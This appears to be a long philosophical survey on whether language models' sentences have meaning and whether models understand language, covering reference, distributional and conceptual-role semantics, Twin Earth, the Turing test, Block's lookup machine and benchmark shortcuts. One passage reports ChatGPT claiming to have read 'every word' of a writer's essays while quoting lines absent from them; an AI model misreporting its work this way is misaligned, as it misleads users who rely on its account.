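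Their evidence comes from speakers' mistakes. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The speaker has used the word "rats" without intending to, and the sentence is false. In another example, a doctor sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

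According to Stone and Stojnić, the process that produces a sound determines which word it is. Psychologists describe speech as beginning with a concept, which activates an entry in the speaker's mental store of words. Related entries also become active, and sometimes the wrong one is selected, so a speaker says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". The speaker has used whichever word was selected, and that word has the meaning the conventions of the language give it.

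They think something similar happens in a language model. During training, occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" change the network's internal numbers differently from occurrences near "din" and "banging". When the model prints "A bat is stuck in the window", it has used the word for the animal if the internal pattern behind the word was formed by text about animals. The model doesn't have to take part in the conventions, just as a chess program can make chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

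This also fits the case in which Sita mistakes a cricket bat for an animal. Her concept of the animal activated the word for the animal, so she said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach the same verdict by appealing to her implicit intention, by which they mean that a thought containing that concept led her to speak. The two accounts are very close here, and differ mainly over whether the process must begin with a thought about animals or selecting the right word is enough.

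Stone and Stojnić use rules of discourse to explain what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" refers to Phil if the second clause describes a response to the first, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts. They argue that these links are part of the language, not guesses about what the speaker has in mind. Their evidence is a sentence in which Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan "and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People find this wrong, although "her" could sensibly refer only to Thatcher. If hearers were just looking for a plausible intention, they should have no trouble with it.

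These rules reduce what intentions must explain, but they don't settle whether Liz's poke was a response or a parallel act. An intentionalist will say that a human speaker's intention settles this. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence as having two possible underlying structures, so they need a fact about the model that determines which one it has produced.

An intentionalist can also object that a slip of the tongue, such as a mistaken "rats", counts as English because the speaker belongs to a community whose members usually mean what they say. This is a good reason not to infer that language could exist without minds. But a chatbot's sentences also come from a practice among people with intentions. The examples show that a particular sentence can have a meaning nobody intended, which is all that Stone and Stojnić need for the bat sentence.

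They add that criticism of chatbots depends on their sentences having meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines that weren't in the essays. Calling these replies false assumes that they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the replies are false on their most natural interpretation, which is enough for most practical purposes. But then a reader who calls them false is judging her own interpretation, and that seems too weak a criticism of the chatbot's output.

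### What follows about understanding

If a model's sentences have meaning, "A bat is stuck in the window" is true or false depending on what is in the window, and a reader who relies on it can be misled. It doesn't follow that the model has asserted the sentence or that anybody vouches for it. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar", which a simple program for paraphrasing retrieved text could also clear. Lederman and Mahowald say that a system can produce meaningful sentences, as a photocopier does, without understanding them.

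Externalism makes meaning even less useful as evidence of understanding. Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him, because reference requires so little. In the same way, a shared history of use might connect a model's word "bat" to bats even if the model couldn't use the word sensibly in a new situation. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference but points out that the causal chain doesn't explain how a network selects and combines what goes with a word in a given context. That explanation would have to come from the network's internal workings.

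The reverse inference fails too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the sentences are meaningless from the premise that models lack the relevant beliefs and intentions, so the meaninglessness can't be further evidence for that premise. Their account of implicit belief leaves it partly open to research whether models have these beliefs and intentions. On that account, a system has an implicit belief about something if it contains internal units that correspond to the thing's parts and vary systematically with the properties of those parts. Researchers can look for such units in a trained network.

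## The view that meaning lies in relations among words

Philosophers who appeal to a word's history look for its meaning in a connection between the word and something in the world. Philosophers in a rival tradition look for it in connections among words, or among the concepts that words express. For example, to know what "Tuesday" means is to know that it follows Monday, precedes Wednesday and comes once a week, which nobody could learn by observing a single Tuesday. If much of meaning is like this, text contains much of what Bender and Koller thought it lacked, and a system could learn it by predicting text.

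### Meaning as distribution

Firth and Harris held that words with similar meanings occur near similar words. A program can apply this idea by counting how often each word occurs near certain other words. "Near" usually means within five words, according to *Reasoning about Meaning in Natural Language with Compact Closed Categories* (2014). The counts for a word form a list of numbers called a vector. In an example from *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010), "dog" occurs near "eat" six times, near "sleep" five times and near "run" seven times. The other counts below are invented.

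| | eat | sleep | run | repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| cat | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| engine | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

To compare two words, the program multiplies their counts column by column and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that common words don't score highly just for being common:

similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

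The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "dog" and "cat" the numerator is 6×5 + 5×7 + 7×4 + 0×0 = 93, and the lengths are about 10.5 and 9.5, so the similarity is 0.93. A score of 1 means that two words have the same neighbours in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share none. "Dog" and "engine" score 0.41, only because both occur near "run". The program has grouped "dog" with "cat" without any information about animals, and the two words need never have occurred together.

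Real systems used tens of thousands of context words and did surprisingly well. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) reports that a 2003 system scored 92.5% on synonym questions from TOEFL, an exam for foreign learners of English, compared with an average of 64.5% for people. A 2006 system scored 56% on analogy questions from an American college entrance test, where people averaged 57%.

Similarity of context doesn't fully account for meaning, though, because knowing what a word means includes knowing what follows from it and what it rules out. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so counting the words around them puts them close together. Someone who knew only that they were close wouldn't know that a drink can't be both.

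Trained networks capture more than closeness between words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an early result in which researchers subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman" and got roughly the vector for "queen". The direction from one word's vector to another's can therefore correspond to a particular relation. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, points out that a transformer also takes the surrounding words into account, so "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

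### Conceptual role

Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from the inferences and associations that link it to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used the theory against the octopus argument. In their view, Bender and Koller simply assume that words get their meaning from what they refer to, and this assumption is wrong for many words. Nobody can point to justice or wit, for example. People understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. They can also reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio.

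Piantadosi and Hill extend the point to ordinary objects. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but English speakers would also accept stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, stamps larger than a house for very large packages, or stamps made of scent for intelligent ants. They would accept these without having thought of them before, so their concept can't depend on a list of examples. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The meaning of "stamp" is tied to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it changes when they do. For example, once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

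Physics provides another example, which they take from Ned Block. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Few people can say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

These examples are evidence against the simple theory that a word means the object it names. But Bender and Koller's definition ties expressions to what people try to communicate, not to objects, so "justice" isn't a counterexample to it. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. They agree that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. The two sides differ mainly over how much of a word's role a learner can get from text.

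Piantadosi and Hill think a learner can get a lot from text, because people's concepts produced it. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a mathematical result from 1980, that a single series of measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system that varies in several dimensions. The result doesn't apply directly to language, but it is a good reason to distrust intuitions about what a learner can't recover from text. Their other example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. This comparison is less helpful, because AlphaFold's data included the positions of the surrounding atoms, whereas a language model gets only words.

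They conclude that nobody can tell what a system means from its design, training data or objective. A symbol means "and" if combining it with the symbols for "true" and "false" gives "true" for two truths and "false" otherwise. To find out whether a network contains such a symbol, researchers have to examine how its internal states affect one another. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick also thinks the question requires research on models' representations, not only thought experiments.

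A familiar difficulty for conceptual role theory is that no two people connect their concepts in the same way. A postal worker and a child have different beliefs about stamps, so if every connection counts, they mean different things by the word. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that roles overlap and that meaning comes in degrees. "Water" had a meaning before anyone knew its chemical composition, and the discovery made the concept richer. On this view, language models can share part of what people mean, but it doesn't establish how much is enough.

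### Language as the totality of texts

Piantadosi and Hill treat text as evidence of how concepts are related. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) doesn't treat text as evidence of anything else. Borchmann, a researcher at the software company Snowflake, draws on Witold Mańczak, a Polish linguist who died in 2016. Mańczak defined language as everything that people say and write. He saw grammar as a summary of its most frequent patterns, and distinguished rules from exceptions by how common they are.

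Mańczak also thought linguists should test an analysis by using it to build sentences, just as chemists confirm that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen by making it from them. He complained that Chomsky needed ten pages to analyse "Sincerity may frighten the boy," when five simple rules were enough to construct it. Borchmann argues that language models pass Mańczak's test on a huge scale by using frequency and analogy. But the test can't show which analysis is correct, because Mańczak's five rules and a network with billions of parameters can both produce the sentence.

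Mańczak compared language to mathematics. Mathematicians prove most statements from other statements but accept a few as axioms, and speakers can likewise define most words using other words but have to treat a few as self-evident. Borchmann infers that a model can use "justice" correctly if it has mastered the word's relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. In Borchmann's view, whether this counts as humanlike understanding is irrelevant, just as nobody needs a calculator to understand what "1 + 2" means.

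The comparison with axioms doesn't solve Harnad's problem, since the self-evident words must still get their meaning from somewhere. Borchmann claims only that text is enough in the vast majority of cases, not that this is a complete theory of meaning. To critics who say that language models have no model of the world, Borchmann replies that language is a self-contained universe of texts and not a map of physical reality. This follows from Mańczak's definition, but it won't satisfy the critics. If language is only text, a text predictor models language, but the critics are asking whether it also represents physical things such as bridges.

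Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, goes further, arguing that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in producing more language, imagery and coordinated human action. Barenholtz holds that language models reveal this by writing coherently without any contact with reality. But coherence doesn't make truth irrelevant. If someone announces that a bridge is closed when it is open, and all the drivers turn round, the announcement has coordinated their actions but is still false.

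### Two readings of "meaning is use"

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Both sides cite this remark because "use" can mean either a word's occurrences among other words, which a program can count, or what people do with the word. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. Wittgenstein called the whole practice, words and actions together, a language game.

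A transcript of the builders' game would be almost useless to a learner. The game has only four words, for blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, so a reader could learn the order in which the builder called for them but not that anyone brought them. Ordinary text is far more informative because people also write about what they do with slabs. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes "co-text", the text around a word, from "context", the wider human practice that the word belongs to. Durt argues that models have only co-text, but that co-text makes up for the missing context remarkably well because human practice has shaped its patterns. Durt still thinks that models don't understand meaning.

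The philosopher Robert Brandom developed the idea that meaning comes from use into a theory called inferentialism, which holds that sentences get their meaning from their place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says "The bridge is closed" is committed to what follows from it, such as that nobody can drive across. Others may ask for reasons, and the speaker is entitled to the claim if she has good ones, such as having seen the barrier. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements as if they were keeping score.

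Inferentialism can also support either side. A model can often say what follows from a sentence and give reasons for believing it, which looks like part of the sentence's inferential role. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) emphasises scorekeeping instead, and describes conversation with a language model as a new kind of language game in which people do all the scorekeeping. People judge whether the output is correct and are responsible for what happens if somebody acts on it. The model makes no commitments, because it doesn't belong to a practice in which others can challenge it, penalise it and withdraw its entitlements.

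Fenoglio thinks that more capable models won't change this, because having commitments depends on a system's position among people and not on its abilities. So no test of its behaviour could show that it has them. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. The view is reasonable as an account of responsibility, but it would be a strange account of understanding, because it would imply that a change in institutions could make a system understand language without changing anything inside it.

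Inferentialists have their own reason to look beyond text. Someone who sees a cat may say "This is a cat," and someone who hears "Mind the step" may lift a foot. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism must ground meaning in the world through such links between language, perception and action. If a word's role includes these links, a model trained only on text can acquire only part of it.

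### The same relations on Twin Earth

A learner might get every relation among words right and still not have settled what the words refer to. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, sets his story of Twin Earth in 1750, before chemists on either planet know what their water is made of. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth with the same thoughts and feelings. They both believe that water quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes. But Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, while his double's refers to XYZ, a different compound. Putnam's reason is that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples people call by that name, and it may take years of research to find out what counts as the same. He concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head".

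The argument holds even when some people know the difference between the substances. Putnam also imagines that people on Twin Earth make their pots out of molybdenum, which they call "aluminum", and call aluminum "molybdenum". Metallurgists on either planet could easily tell the two metals apart, but ordinary speakers on the two planets may have exactly the same thoughts about "aluminum" while referring to different metals.

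The argument applies to language models. Suppose that everything people had written by 1750 was identical on the two planets. Training the same network in the same way on either planet's texts would produce the same parameters, so no relation among the network's internal states could make its word "water" refer to H₂O rather than XYZ.

Piantadosi and Hill can accept this conclusion, since they treat reference as only one part of meaning. The two Oscars seem to share most of what they mean by "water". Both would expect it to put out a fire, for example. A defender could also combine conceptual role with externalism, so that a word's history determines its referent and its relations to other words determine the rest of its meaning. A model would then be no worse off than Oscar, whose thoughts don't determine the referent either. But a defender who says this gives up the claim that relations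 among words are enough for meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that conceptual roles alone could give a model's outputs their meaning.

### The permutation objection

Twin Earth changes what a few words refer to, while Putnam's permutation argument changes what all of them refer to. Suppose a world contains only Ann and Bob, and "Ann is taller than Bob" is true. If "Ann" instead referred to Bob, "Bob" referred to Ann, and "taller" meant shorter, the sentence would still be true, although all three words would have changed their meaning.

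Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, explain how to reinterpret any consistent set of sentences while keeping them all true. If we take an interpretation that makes the sentences true, swap the things they are about for others, and change what each predicate applies to to match, every sentence remains true. The new interpretation can even be about completely different things, as long as there are the right number of them.

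Putnam also showed that the words in a sentence can refer to different things without changing the possible circumstances in which the sentence is true. His example was "A cat is on a mat." When a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. When a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual referents. In all other cases, they refer to things that make the sentence false. The sentence is then true whenever it would normally be true, but it is often about cherries.

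As Williams notes, the worry goes back at least to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell. With enough objects and a free choice of relations among them, almost any structure can be found almost anywhere. The logical symbols in Piantadosi and Hill's example have the same problem. Swapping "true" and "false" turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or", so the relations among these four symbols don't determine which one means "and".

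Many people would reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is "just adding more theory", because the word "cause" can be interpreted strangely too. But supporters of causal theories can say that causation itself determines what a word refers to, however anyone interprets the word "cause". A language model would then need a suitable causal connection to cats for its word "cat" to refer to them, perhaps through the people who wrote its training text.

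David Lewis replied in 1984 that the world makes some interpretations better than others. For example, cats form a natural group, but a group that contains cats in some circumstances and cherries in others does not. Lewis accepted that a little uncertainty would remain. Bas van Fraassen thinks the apparent paradox disappears once we consider the people who use a language and how they use it. This is plausible for human speakers, but it is disputed whether a language model uses language in the relevant sense. Lewis's reply is easier to apply to models because it relies on facts about the world rather than the speaker.

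Williams discusses an answer to the octopus argument from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who appeals to the structure itself. Suppose someone has a list of the distances between four named towns and a map that marks the towns without naming them. If all the distances are different, there is only one way to put the names on the map, but if the towns form a square, there are several. The relations among colours may be irregular enough to allow only one match between colours and words. A network whose vectors for colour words had the same pattern could then provide the right word for each colour without learning from labelled examples. Experiments have found partial matches of this kind, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that simple linear maps can align vectors from text with vectors from images.

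Søgaard's reply avoids the permutation objection by keeping the relations fixed. Putnam can reinterpret "taller" to mean shorter, but someone labelling the map has to match distances with distances. With language models, the researcher chooses to compare closeness between vectors with similarity between colours. A successful match shows that text contains enough structure to tell colours apart, but not yet that the network's states were about colours before the researcher made the comparison.

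### Structure that a system uses

Williams proposes a condition that could fill this gap. A match between internal states and the world gives those states content only if the system exploits the match to succeed at its task. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. According to several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. The rat succeeds because the pattern of connections matches the layout of its surroundings.

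The condition has two parts. First, the internal relation must affect what the system does. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some pattern in the street outside, but no process in the brain responds to those shades. Second, the match must help explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. Likewise, a match with cherries wouldn't explain how someone uses the word "cat" to find a lost cat.

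A language model could meet the first part of the condition and still represent only words. Patterns in how people use colour words partly match the relations among the colours, so a network might exploit its match with the word patterns and match the colours only as a side effect. To decide which match the network exploits, Williams has to determine what its task is. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

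Williams looks to training for the answer, as a biologist might look to natural selection to explain why frogs snap at flies. Pretraining favours probable text whether or not it is true. Post-training with human ratings can favour an answer because it is true, so it can give a model the task of getting facts right. A model with only pretraining may still use real geography to help it predict text. For example, to imitate somebody who is bad at geography, it might first compute the correct capital and then give a different one.

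Researchers could test whether the model exploits a match with the world by changing its internal structure. They could move the structure closer either to the real pairs of countries and capitals or to the pairs of words that occur together most often. These pairs can differ, since "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". If the first change improved performance more, that would be evidence that the model exploits the match. Williams finds existing experiments suggestive but thinks researchers have not yet made this comparison properly.

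Human ratings are an imperfect link to the facts, because raters reward what they believe. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, their ratings would favour "Sydney". Training on fact-checked answers would be a better way to meet Williams's condition.

Since the condition takes a system's history into account, it may also give a different result on Twin Earth. Suppose people on Earth checked one model's answers, and people on Twin Earth checked those of an otherwise identical model. H₂O would help explain why the first model's answers about "water" were correct, and XYZ would help explain why the second's were. The models could then represent different liquids even though their internal structures were the same.

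## Whether performance shows understanding

A teacher can test whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems, including some the pupil hasn't seen before. She doesn't need a theory of meaning to do this. Some philosophers and scientists think the same method is good enough for machines. Some of them hold that using language competently is all there is to understanding it. Others make the weaker claim that competent use is the best evidence of understanding anyone can get.

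### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed a game to replace it. A man and a woman exchange messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The players type their answers so that the machine's voice and appearance don't count against it.

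Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The imagined player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A slow, wrong answer can help a machine pass as human, because instant, perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing admitted that a machine might therefore think in its own way and still lose, so a loss would prove little. But he thought this needn't trouble anyone if a machine did play well, which would count in its favour.

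Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance" gives a philosophical reason for judging understanding by behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work out its next move from its circuits, but can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win and can see the threats on the board. Dennett held that if this way of predicting a system works reliably, and nothing simpler works as well, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that anyone does. A thermostat hardly qualifies, because it is just as easy to predict from its design. A chatbot is a better candidate, because a user who asks it why lorries can't cross a bridge can predict a good deal about the reply by assuming that it has understood the question, whereas doing its billions of multiplications by hand is impractical.

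On Dennett's view, the kind of mistakes a system makes matters as much as its score. If a model makes mistakes that nobody who understood the question would make, treating it as something that understands leads to bad predictions.

### The argument from use

The psychologist Gary Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), argues that models already meet a behavioural standard for having learned language: "What counts is use!" People use language to do things, such as working out what others are thinking, telling them about a goal and persuading them to help. Lupyan's five-year-old is very good at this but can't diagram a sentence or explain why one is ungrammatical. Lupyan therefore considers it absurd to conclude from a model's poor sentence diagrams that it hasn't learned language. Lupyan adds that models have passed the Turing test, citing a 2025 study by Jones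 and Bergen, and that people will have to get used to a "post-Turing test era".

Most of this success depends on post-training. Lupyan says that models with only pretraining make "lousy conversationalists" despite all they have absorbed, and that the public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, pretrained models could write an implausible sentence on request ("A cat barks at the dog") but struggled to write a truly meaningless one. A little further training brought out their ability to separate grammar from sense, though the training examples included no judgments about grammar. In another informal test, people and GPT-5 wrote the most meaningless grammatical sentences they could, such as "Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle", and raters found the two sets about equally meaningless.

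Lupyan compares the situation to a short story by Terry Bisson in which bears discover fire. People could insist that bears aren't the kind of animal that can control fire, so it must be a trick. Or they could admit that they had been wrong about bears, or about what controlling fire takes. The comparison works well for the use of language, which anyone can observe, just as anyone could observe the bears' fire. It works less well for understanding, because people disagree about how to test for it.

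Lupyan also asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can all be too credulous to tell competent language from parroting. The number alone proves little, because far simpler programs have fooled people. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody," the program ranked "father" above "everybody" and produced a question about what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. But people who set out to test the program were rarely fooled for long. Millions of people have tested chatbots in every way they could think of, and that testing is better evidence than the number of users.

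### A machine with every answer on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block uses Weizenbaum's program to argue that human judges are unreliable at assessing intelligence. They may be too easily fooled, or may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. To make the behavioural view as strong as possible, Block removes the judge and defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". Because the definition requires only a capacity, a person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still count as intelligent.

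Block then describes a machine that fits the definition but, in his view, has no intelligence. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In his thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. For consistency, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They then put the list on tape.

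The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations on the tape that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on like this for an hour, and its replies always make sense. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the tape.

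Block argues that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own even though somebody designed it, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents produced it. He compares his own machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is a brilliant player. Block doesn't require machines to think as people do, since Martians might reason by quite different methods and still be intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing good answers don't count as intelligent, and that looking them up in a list is one of those ways.

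A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour after all, not in its internal processes. One weakness is that the machine couldn't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished the tape. Block had anticipated this and suggested that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

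### Why the machine can't exist

Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the interrogator makes thirty remarks in the hour and chooses each from a thousand possibilities, far fewer than a real interrogator would have. The programmers would need replies for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. People who define intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour are making a claim about the concept, and one conceivable exception refutes it. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for the view that competent use is all there is to understanding. It is a much smaller problem for the view that competent use is good evidence of understanding. A footprint is good evidence that someone walked past, even though it is logically possible that the wind made it.

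In practice, stored lists soon fail to cover new text, as the trigram model's table of counts did with new newspaper articles. A system that responds well to thousands of words of new text must be using some procedure that covers many cases, rather than finding its responses in a list. The wider the range of new cases it handles, the fewer procedures could explain its success.

This doesn't yet show that the procedure amounts to understanding. A system might rely on a feature of the questions that usually accompanies the right answer but has little to do with what the questions mean. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They can test for it by changing the questions so that the shortcut fails but a person who understood them would still do well.

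### When the clues disappear

Several early successes disappeared after such changes. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer (2022) describe a test in which a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements the argument depends on. One argument says that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't be barred from full citizenship for life. The choices are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The argument makes sense only if the first is true.

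Google's BERT did nearly as well as people on this test. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that words such as "not" appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so a system could do well by looking for them. When Niven and Kao changed the questions so that these words no longer indicated the answer, BERT did little better than guessing.

The same year, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. In ordinary test sets, when the second sentence uses only words from the first, it usually does follow. McCoy and colleagues wrote pairs in which it doesn't, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor." BERT usually answered that it did, and scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs test whether a model can work out who did what to whom, which Church and Mercer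 had called understanding.

BERT is a small model by today's standards, and it had learned these shortcuts from the training examples that came with the tests. Its failures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can score highly by using shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that, for models trained on trillions of words, any test may contain correlations too subtle for people to notice. No score could refute that suggestion, and it becomes a weaker objection as the range of tests grows, since a correlation that gives the right answer in every new situation is hardly a shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer acknowledge this when they ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious".

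A model's failure can also have more than one explanation. To test whether children know that other people can have false beliefs, psychologists tell them stories, such as one about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Keller and Eisenmann report that in 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the ordinary version but often still answered that the person would expect chocolate. This looks like a memorised answer to a famous test, but later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what the change implied, such as that people can see into a transparent bag. In those cases the model had misjudged what the person could see rather than misunderstood beliefs.

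### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic recent case against trusting test scores. It argues that exams work for people, despite covering a tiny part of what a student might do with a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, fairly predictable ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

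Mancoridis and colleagues put this in symbols. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* gives each string a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions such that, for any interpretation *f* a person might have,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

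A person who gets the keystone questions right therefore understands the concept. Nothing guarantees this for a model, which might misunderstand the concept in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets every question in *S* right but its interpretation still differs from *f*\* somewhere. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, supposedly façades with nothing behind them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme but completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

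To find out how common this is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. They then set three kinds of task on the concepts each model had defined correctly. The published rate for the first kind must be halved to get the share of wrong answers, because they doubled that share so that 1 would mean pure guessing.

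| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The models varied a good deal. When writing examples, Claude 3.5 failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers were consistent. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it which one it had written. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about a third of cases. Those of OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, conflicted in fewer than 2%. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and then marked the answers. Claude correctly answered a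 question about second cousins, wrote another about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered "third cousins" and then marked that answer as incorrect. Across all the models, about 31% of the marks were wrong. On this test o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, despite writing out its reasoning.

These results are good evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign of understanding in a model than in a person. How much weaker is hard to say, because nobody gave people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that anyone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Their argument is convincing for rhymes. It is less convincing for the psychology tasks, in which models had to find biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, because many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would still miss it in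 a stranger's account of a quarrel.

Their definition is also very demanding, since one wrong answer anywhere makes *f* differ from *f*\*. To address the worry that a single definition is too easy a keystone, they added questions about examples and found that this helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. A model that was right 90% of the time, with random errors, would do so for only about 35% of concepts.

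The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but this doesn't affect the argument about exams. Like Lupyan, Mancoridis and colleagues judge understanding by what a model does with a concept. They object only to judging it by a few questions designed for people.

### Easy questions and open problems

More recent evidence about simple mistakes comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), which collected 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each built around an original that had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one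 of five models also had to fail the original at least once in four tries.

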